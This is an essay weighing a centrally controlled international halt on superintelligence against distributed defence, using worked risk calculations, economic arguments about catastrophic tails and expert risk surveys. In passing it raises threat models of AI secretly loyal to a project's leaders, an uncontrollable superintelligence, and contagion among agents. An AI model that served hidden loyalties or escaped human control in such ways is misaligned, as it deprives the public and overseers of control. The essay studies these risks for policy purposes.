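In a 2008 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Spread evenly, that is about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of such a government arising. He called the figure a guess and said he had never lost sleep over it. But he also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, and that uniting against a threat might be more dangerous than the threat itself.

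In a draft quoted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that totalitarian states last if each leader's successor remains a believer. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would remove these outside examples. The MIRI draft leaves the US and China as separate rivals with different systems, so each could still see how the other lives.

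Advanced AI might solve the problem of succession in another way. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions run by such AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military power backed them at the start. Software does not age, and its owners can keep exact copies to check whether later versions have changed. Such AI would be a powerful tool for a dictator, but a working halt would prevent anyone from having it. The danger would be greatest if rulers enforced the halt on others while secretly developing advanced AI themselves.

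*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, treats it as somewhat less pressing than the worst dangers because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps. It would have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. But these steps are not independent, because a regime that already dominated much of the world would find it easier to entrench itself.

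### One AI project or several

A halt that ended successfully might lead directly to concentrated power. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it is that governments have created a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. If that were the only project allowed, whoever controlled it would have a monopoly on the technology that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined a smaller version of this choice in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single Western project would end the race between Western companies but might lead China to speed up. Thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, but what they could steal would be more valuable. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, so its leaders would probably find it easier to build AI that was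 secretly loyal to them.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that one project would be worse than several because of the danger of concentrated power, though they are very uncertain. A single project could have rules that limit its leaders and require it to share its technology. But it would share only as long as it followed those rules, whereas competition forces companies to sell their best systems. A halt avoids this problem while it lasts, because it forbids the technology to everyone. Before lifting the halt, the governments enforcing it would still need to decide how many projects to allow.

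### Controls that governments gave up

Governments have abandoned strict controls on technology before. The United States once classed encryption software as a weapon under its export rules, proposed giving the government a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that courts and later administrations undid most of this. According to Scher and colleagues, the export rules that had held back wider development ended in 1996. Encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping.

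Other controls have lasted. A US law of 1946, still in force eighty years later, makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it, unless officials release it.

Critics of the encryption rules could publish their work, go to court and point to businesses that needed the software. Critics of a halt on superintelligence would find it harder to show that a restriction was unnecessary, because the halt would often outlaw the experiments that might prove it. The Council would have to review the restrictions every three years, but could relax them only by consensus. If each of the two governments independently had a 50% chance of favouring a particular relaxation at each review, the relaxation would have a 94% chance of passing within 30 years. If each had only a 10% chance of favouring it, the probability of its passing in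 that time would be 10%. A mistaken halt could therefore last for decades, although either country could end it by leaving.

### Which failures are total and irreversible

Most failures of the halt would be partial and reversible at first. If the US left or the limits eroded, the world would be back in a race, with more efficient methods and perhaps weaker defences than before. That would be dangerous, but governments could negotiate again. A leak of a model or method could not be reversed, but it would rarely be a total failure, because most models and methods would not be enough to build a superintelligence.

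The words "total" and "irreversible" fit two outcomes. The first is a superintelligence that people cannot control. It could come from a secret project, a country that had left the agreement, or a mistaken decision to lift the halt. But a company could also produce it if there had never been a halt, and hospitals and banks that each defended their own systems could not undo it, so this outcome is not a special weakness of central control. The second is a nuclear war over a mistaken strike, which would be irreversible for its victims, though survivors could probably rebuild some kind of political order.

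The other outcome is that one government, or a pair of them, keeps advanced AI for itself and uses it to stay in power indefinitely. Central control makes this more likely because the halt would first deny advanced AI to everyone else. The enforcers would have to be captured and also secretly violate the halt, so the risk depends heavily on whether outsiders can inspect suspected sites in the United States and China. Under the draft, each of those governments could veto such an inspection.

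## Expected harm and worst-case harm: comparing the two arrangements with numbers

To compare a captured halt with a run of hospital breaches, we need to know how likely each is and how much harm it would do. Nobody has reliable figures for AI, so this example uses invented ones. Both arrangements have the same average harm in the example, so any other difference between them comes from the pattern of failure. One unit of harm is the amount done when one defender fails.

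- **Central control regime:** it has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, and a failure costs 1,000 units.
- **Distributed defence:** 100 defenders each have a 5% chance of failing each year, independently, and each failure costs 1 unit.

The expected harm is 5 units a year under both arrangements (0.005 × 1,000 for the central regime and 100 × 0.05 × 1 for the defenders). But the central regime does no harm in 199 years out of 200, while the defenders get through a year without any failure only about once in 170 years.

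In the worst 1% of years, the central regime fails in half of them, so harm averages 500 units. The defenders' worst 1% of years are those with 11 or more failures, and harm averages about 12 units.

### Adding a shared cause

Now suppose that a tenth of each defender's failures come from a cause that disables all 100, so the beta factor is 0.1. This cause occurs in 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% of years, as often as the central regime fails. In other years, each defender has about a 4.5% chance of failing, independently of the rest.

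| Arrangement | Average harm a year | Average harm in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Central control regime | 5 | 500 |
| Distributed defence, independent failures | 5 | 12 |
| Distributed defence, shared cause, harms add up | 5 | 56 |
| Distributed defence, shared cause, losing everyone costs 1,000 | 9.5 | 506 |

If total harm is the sum of the individual harms, the shared cause makes the worst years almost five times as bad but doesn't change the average. If losing all 100 defenders causes 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, perhaps because patients have nowhere else to go, the defenders have disasters as large and as frequent as the central regime's, in addition to their ordinary failures.

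A formula shows when a shared cause raises the average. Let *N* be the number of defenders, *p* the chance that each one fails, β the shared part of their failures and *J* the harm when all fail together. Ignoring a small overlap, the expected harm is

*Np* + β*p*(*J* − *N*)

The first term is the harm the defenders would do if they failed independently. The second is positive only if *J* is greater than *N*, meaning that a joint failure does more harm than the same number of single failures. If it does less, correlation lowers the average harm. This can happen, as when WannaCry led to far fewer cancelled appointments per NHS trust than an earlier attack on a single trust. The formula assumes that the shared cause leaves each defender's own failure rate unchanged. Contagion, as among OpenAI's agents, can raise that rate, and with it the average harm, even when *J* equals *N*.

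### How much difference a small correlation makes

Statisticians usually describe joint failure by a correlation ρ between any two defenders, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give the variance of the number of failures, a measure of how far it strays from its average:

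*Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*)ρ

There are *N* defenders but *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of them, so with many defenders even a small ρ greatly increases the variance. In the example, the variance is 4.75 + 470ρ. A beta factor of 0.1 gives a ρ of about 0.095, which raises the variance from 4.75 to about 50.

Adding defenders doesn't remove this effect. For the share of defenders that fail, *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017), which deals with loans, splits the variance into a part that shrinks as the pool grows and a part that does not:

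*p*(1 − *p*)ρ + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/*N*

With independent failures, going from 100 defenders to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of that share from 2.2 percentage points to 0.2. With a ρ of 0.095, it falls only from 7.0 points to 6.7.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how bad the worst years are. Hisakado and colleagues also describe the *beta-binomial* model, in which the defenders' failure rate varies from year to year, as it might if attackers were stronger in some years. With the same average and the same ρ, the worst 1% of years in that model average about 39 failures instead of 56, and all 100 defenders practically never fail together. Measuring how often pairs of defenders fail together is therefore not enough to estimate the risk of total failure, which also requires finding out what could disable all of them.

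### The break-even point

With these figures, even a small shared cause gives distributed defence the higher average, because the two arrangements started level and a joint failure costs ten times as much as 100 single ones. If the central regime would do more harm on average than independent defenders, distributed defence can tolerate some correlation. Writing *H* for the central regime's expected harm, the averages are equal when

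β = (*H* − *Np*) / (*p*(*J* − *N*))

If the central regime fails in 1% of years instead of 0.5%, *H* is 10 and the break-even β is 11%. If it fails in 2% of years, the break-even β is 33%. If it fails in 0.5% of years but each defender fails only 2% of the time, the break-even β is 17%.

If losing every defender does as much harm as losing the central regime, the worst years are about equally bad under both arrangements when β*p* equals the central regime's failure rate, because the two disasters are then equally likely. In the original example, the break-even β is 10%. The shared part can be larger if the defenders are more reliable, and when each fails 2% of the time, the break-even β is 25%.

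Pairs of American diesel generators had a β of at most about 1%. At that level, the defenders' average harm would be 5.45 units, and the worst 1% of years would average about 61. But no attacker was searching those generators for a shared flaw, and defenders who all run the same software could easily have a β many times higher.

### Measuring the worst case

The average over the worst 1% of years is called *expected shortfall*. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) proposed it as a replacement for value at risk, a measure used by banks that marks where the worst 1% of cases begin but not how bad they get. Value at risk is 0 for the central regime, because it does no harm in 99.5% of years, and 11 for the independent defenders. A regulator who relied on value at risk would conclude that the central regime was perfectly safe, despite its 1,000-unit disaster.

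Averaging every loss at least as large as the value at risk also fails here. The central regime's value at risk is 0, so the calculation would include every year and give the ordinary average of 5. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) warn that definitions which agree for smoothly varying losses can differ when losses come in jumps, as they do for a regime that either holds or collapses. Their version averages exactly the worst 1% of cases, so it includes only some of the years with no loss.

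Expected shortfall also correctly reflects the benefit of independent failures. A single defender's worst 1% of years all contain a failure, so its expected shortfall is 1 unit, and the separate figures for 100 defenders add up to 100. The expected shortfall for all 100 together is about 12 if they fail independently and 100 if they always fail together. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the combined expected shortfall can never exceed the sum of the separate ones, whereas the combined value at risk can.

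The choice of 1% is arbitrary. Over the worst 10% of years, the central regime averages 50 units and independent defenders about 9. Over the worst 0.5%, the figures are 1,000 and 12. The central regime does worse at all three cutoffs, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which one the analyst chooses.

### Permanent failure adds up

A risk of 0.5% a year seems small, but the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is

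1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 22%

Over the same 50 years, the independent defenders would suffer about 250 failures and repair each one. If a central failure were also repairable, its expected harm would be 250 units too. But if the failure is permanent and causes 1,000 units of harm every year from then on, as an entrenched dictatorship might, the expected total is about 5,900 units, more than 20 times the defenders' total. If β is 0.1, a joint failure of all 100 defenders is as likely as a central failure to happen at least once in 50 years, but it does comparable damage only if they can't rebuild.

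How long the risk lasts therefore matters as much as its yearly size. A central regime that ended after five years would have a 2.5% chance of permanent failure. One that lasted 50 years but halved its yearly risk every decade would have a chance of about 9%. Keeping the 50-year total below 1% at a constant yearly risk would require a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000 a year, which is too low for a short record to demonstrate. The lower risk of a short regime is an argument for temporary emergency powers, provided that their holders actually give them up.

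### Should the average decide?

Someone who cares only about expected harm would be indifferent between the central regime and the independent defenders, but most people probably would not be. A society can plan for about five small failures a year, whereas losing 1,000 units at once may destroy its means of recovering. If so, the figure of 1,000 units understates the harm of the disaster, and someone who favours judging by expected harm would raise the figure and still compare the averages.

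In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that no finite price can be put on some catastrophic risks. He studied risks with *fat tails*, where extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. Suppose that harms ten times as large are ten times as rare: 1,000 units in 0.5% of years, 10,000 in 0.05%, 100,000 in 0.005% and so on. Each step adds 5 units to the average annual harm, which grows without limit. If harms ten times as large were a hundred times as rare, the steps would add 5, 0.5, 0.05 and so on, and the average would approach about 5.6.

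Weitzman expected fat tails because people have too little experience of extreme events to know how rare they are, and this uncertainty raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes. By his "dismal theorem", the expected loss is then infinite under certain assumptions, unless the analyst sets a limit on how bad the end of civilisation would be, and the answer depends heavily on this limit. In one of his examples, which assumes a high limit and about a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so comparable nightmares, though he thought climate change more worrying than any of them.

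William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the theorem's assumptions were too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that it requires both very fat tails and a harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that reasoned this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Real societies do not reason this way, and Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad.

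Nordhaus suggested a practical test, with earthquakes as an example. Planners first work out how far from a fault people should build if they ignore every earthquake rarer than once in 100 years. They then repeat the calculation for once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, the rare events may matter, but ordinary analysis still works. If the distance keeps growing as planners include rarer earthquakes, there is no best policy. He concluded that nobody had yet found a convincing case where this happens.

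His most useful point for choosing between central control and distributed defence is that the theorem contains no policies. A terrible outcome affects a choice only if its probability differs between the options. If an uncontrollable superintelligence were equally likely under either arrangement, it would cancel out of the comparison, however bad it was. Weitzman asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of remedies such as nuclear power. Central control is a similar remedy, because it may make one catastrophe less likely while making another, permanent dictatorship, more likely. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution, but we can't use it to determine which arrangement is more cautious.

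### Limits on the chance of ruin

Another approach is to set a ceiling on the probability of ruin and then choose whichever option under that ceiling does the least harm on average. A ceiling of 1% over 50 years would rule out the central regime in the example if its failures were permanent, and would allow the defenders if they could recover from a joint failure.

A ceiling on the chance of ruin is easy to explain and to write into law. But it treats a 0.9% chance as acceptable and a 1.1% chance as intolerable, and it doesn't favour options well below the ceiling over those just below it. If every option, including doing nothing, is over the ceiling, the rule rejects them all. The sensible fallback is to choose the option with the smallest chance of ruin, which is close to a rule Nick Bostrom proposed.

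Bostrom's rule, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his view that, for one kind of utilitarian, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

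Under maxipok, the defenders' five small failures a year barely matter. The rule would favour distributed defence if a central failure meant a permanent, terrible dictatorship and the defenders could always recover, but it would favour central control if nothing else could prevent extinction. People who accept the rule can therefore still disagree about which arrangement it supports.

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the Maxipok rule in *Against Maxipok* (2026), arguing that it depends on nearly all possible futures being either close to the best or close to worthless. They imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but lock in authoritarian control and make future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government because a 5% loss is not drastic. But if a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and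 95 with it. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

One defence of the all-or-nothing view is that any society wise enough to survive would eventually reach the best kind of future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that only it matters. They reply that different groups will probably control different shares of the resources, so the future could be good in any proportion. They are also unsure which theory of value is right, and averaging over several theories gives middling futures some weight.

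If MacAskill and Assadi are right, the 1,000 units in the example need not represent a complete loss. A central regime could do great harm without ever failing dramatically, by making a mediocre arrangement permanent. They suggest delaying irreversible decisions where possible and writing major treaties so that they lapse unless governments renew them.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

All these yardsticks need at least a rough probability of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, deny that anyone has one. They consider three ways of justifying such a figure:

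- **Past cases.** A car insurer can look up similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. AI has no comparable physical model.
- **Judgement.** In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median expert forecaster gave 0.38%. The gap between the upper quarter of AI experts and the lower quarter of forecasters was at least a factor of 100, after months of trying to persuade each other.

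A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster did worse than one who always gave the true probability. Forecasters could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters a hundredfold and still have excellent records. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of such forecasts, and should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

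Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site where Hickman worked, put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators still predicted that Russia would not invade. It invaded on 24 February. The example shows that numerical forecasts can track evidence about an unusual event. But that question had an answer within three months, and wars have many precedents, so the example is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction can do the same.

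A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that when nobody knows the risk, a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Weitzman had made a similar complaint about economists who treated small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero.

The objection most weakens precise claims about a central regime's reliability. Suppose its designers calculate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, but there is a 5% chance that their calculation is worthless and the true rate is 2% a year. The overall rate is then about 1 in 900, eleven times what they calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they are wrong.

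### What 272 experts thought

More recently, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from AI risk specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see each other's reasons and can then revise their estimates. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those they knew about. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or rights.

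| Chance of a catastrophe, 2025–2030 | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-driven concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |

People argue for central control mainly because of dangerous capabilities, and against it mainly because of concentration of power. The experts rated the two dangers about equally, with heavily overlapping 95% confidence intervals (17–26% and 12–25%). Slightly more of them named concentration of power (23.5%) than dangerous capabilities (21.6%) among their top three concerns. They also expected practical safeguards to reduce both risks, so governments may be able to reduce one danger without increasing the other.

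These figures can't go straight into the worked example. Spread evenly, 18% over five years is about 3.9% a year, nearly eight times the central regime's assumed failure rate. But the survey's category covers companies and other groups that gain power through AI, as well as regulators that abuse it. A $100 billion catastrophe would also be far from total or permanent. Saeri and colleagues stress that the numbers are beliefs, not frequencies, that the participants were not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for surveys like this may be unusually worried. Even so, they note that many official approaches to risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

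The experts gave at least 18 of the 24 risks a 10% or higher chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If these 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or higher. If they all came from the same few causes, it could be as low as the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

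They raise a similar worry about the safeguards. The experts gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm. But competition could push developers both to cut corners and to lobby for weaker rules, so developers' precautions and government rules might weaken together instead of one making up for the other.

### Which inputs change the ranking

The first row of the table shows the least favourable version of distributed defence, in which a shared cause accounts for a tenth of failures and losing all 100 defenders causes 1,000 units of harm. Because the inputs are so uncertain, each later row changes one of them.

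| Change | Central: average | Central: worst 1% | Distributed: average | Distributed: worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 500 | 9.5 | 506 |
| Central regime fails in 2% of years | 20 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 506 |
| Central regime fails in 0.1% of years | 1 | 100 | 9.5 | 506 |
| Each defender fails in 2% of years | 5 | 500 | 3.8 | 205 |
| Shared cause behind 2% of failures | 5 | 500 | 5.9 | 110 |
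| Losing all defenders costs 100 | 5 | 500 | 5 | 56 |
| Losing all defenders costs 5,000 | 5 | 500 | 29.5 | 2,506 |

Changing the central regime's failure rate can reverse the ranking on both measures, and this rate has the least evidence behind it. Varying it from 0.1% to 2% is enough to make either arrangement look clearly better, and the tournament's forecasters disagreed by more than that. Anyone who favours central control because it rarely fails needs good grounds for thinking the rate is near the bottom of that range.

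Making the defenders more reliable, or reducing what they share, depends less on guesswork, because organisations can count their own breaches and trace their suppliers. When a shared cause is behind only 2% of failures, the central regime does slightly less harm on average, but its worst years are between four and five times as bad as those under distributed defence. Someone who preferred distributed defence in that case would be accepting an average of 0.9 more units of harm a year in exchange for less harm in the worst years.

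The table leaves out whether a failure is permanent, which can matter more than everything it includes. Suppose a central failure caused 1,000 units of harm every year for the rest of a 50-year period, while the defenders recovered from each joint failure within a year. Expected harm over the period would be about 5,900 units for the central regime and 475 for the defenders, even with the shared cause. If the central regime could recover and the defenders could not, distributed defence would be far worse. So being able to restart hospitals after a joint failure, or to remove a regulator that has gone wrong, may reduce harm more than making either arrangement fail slightly less often.
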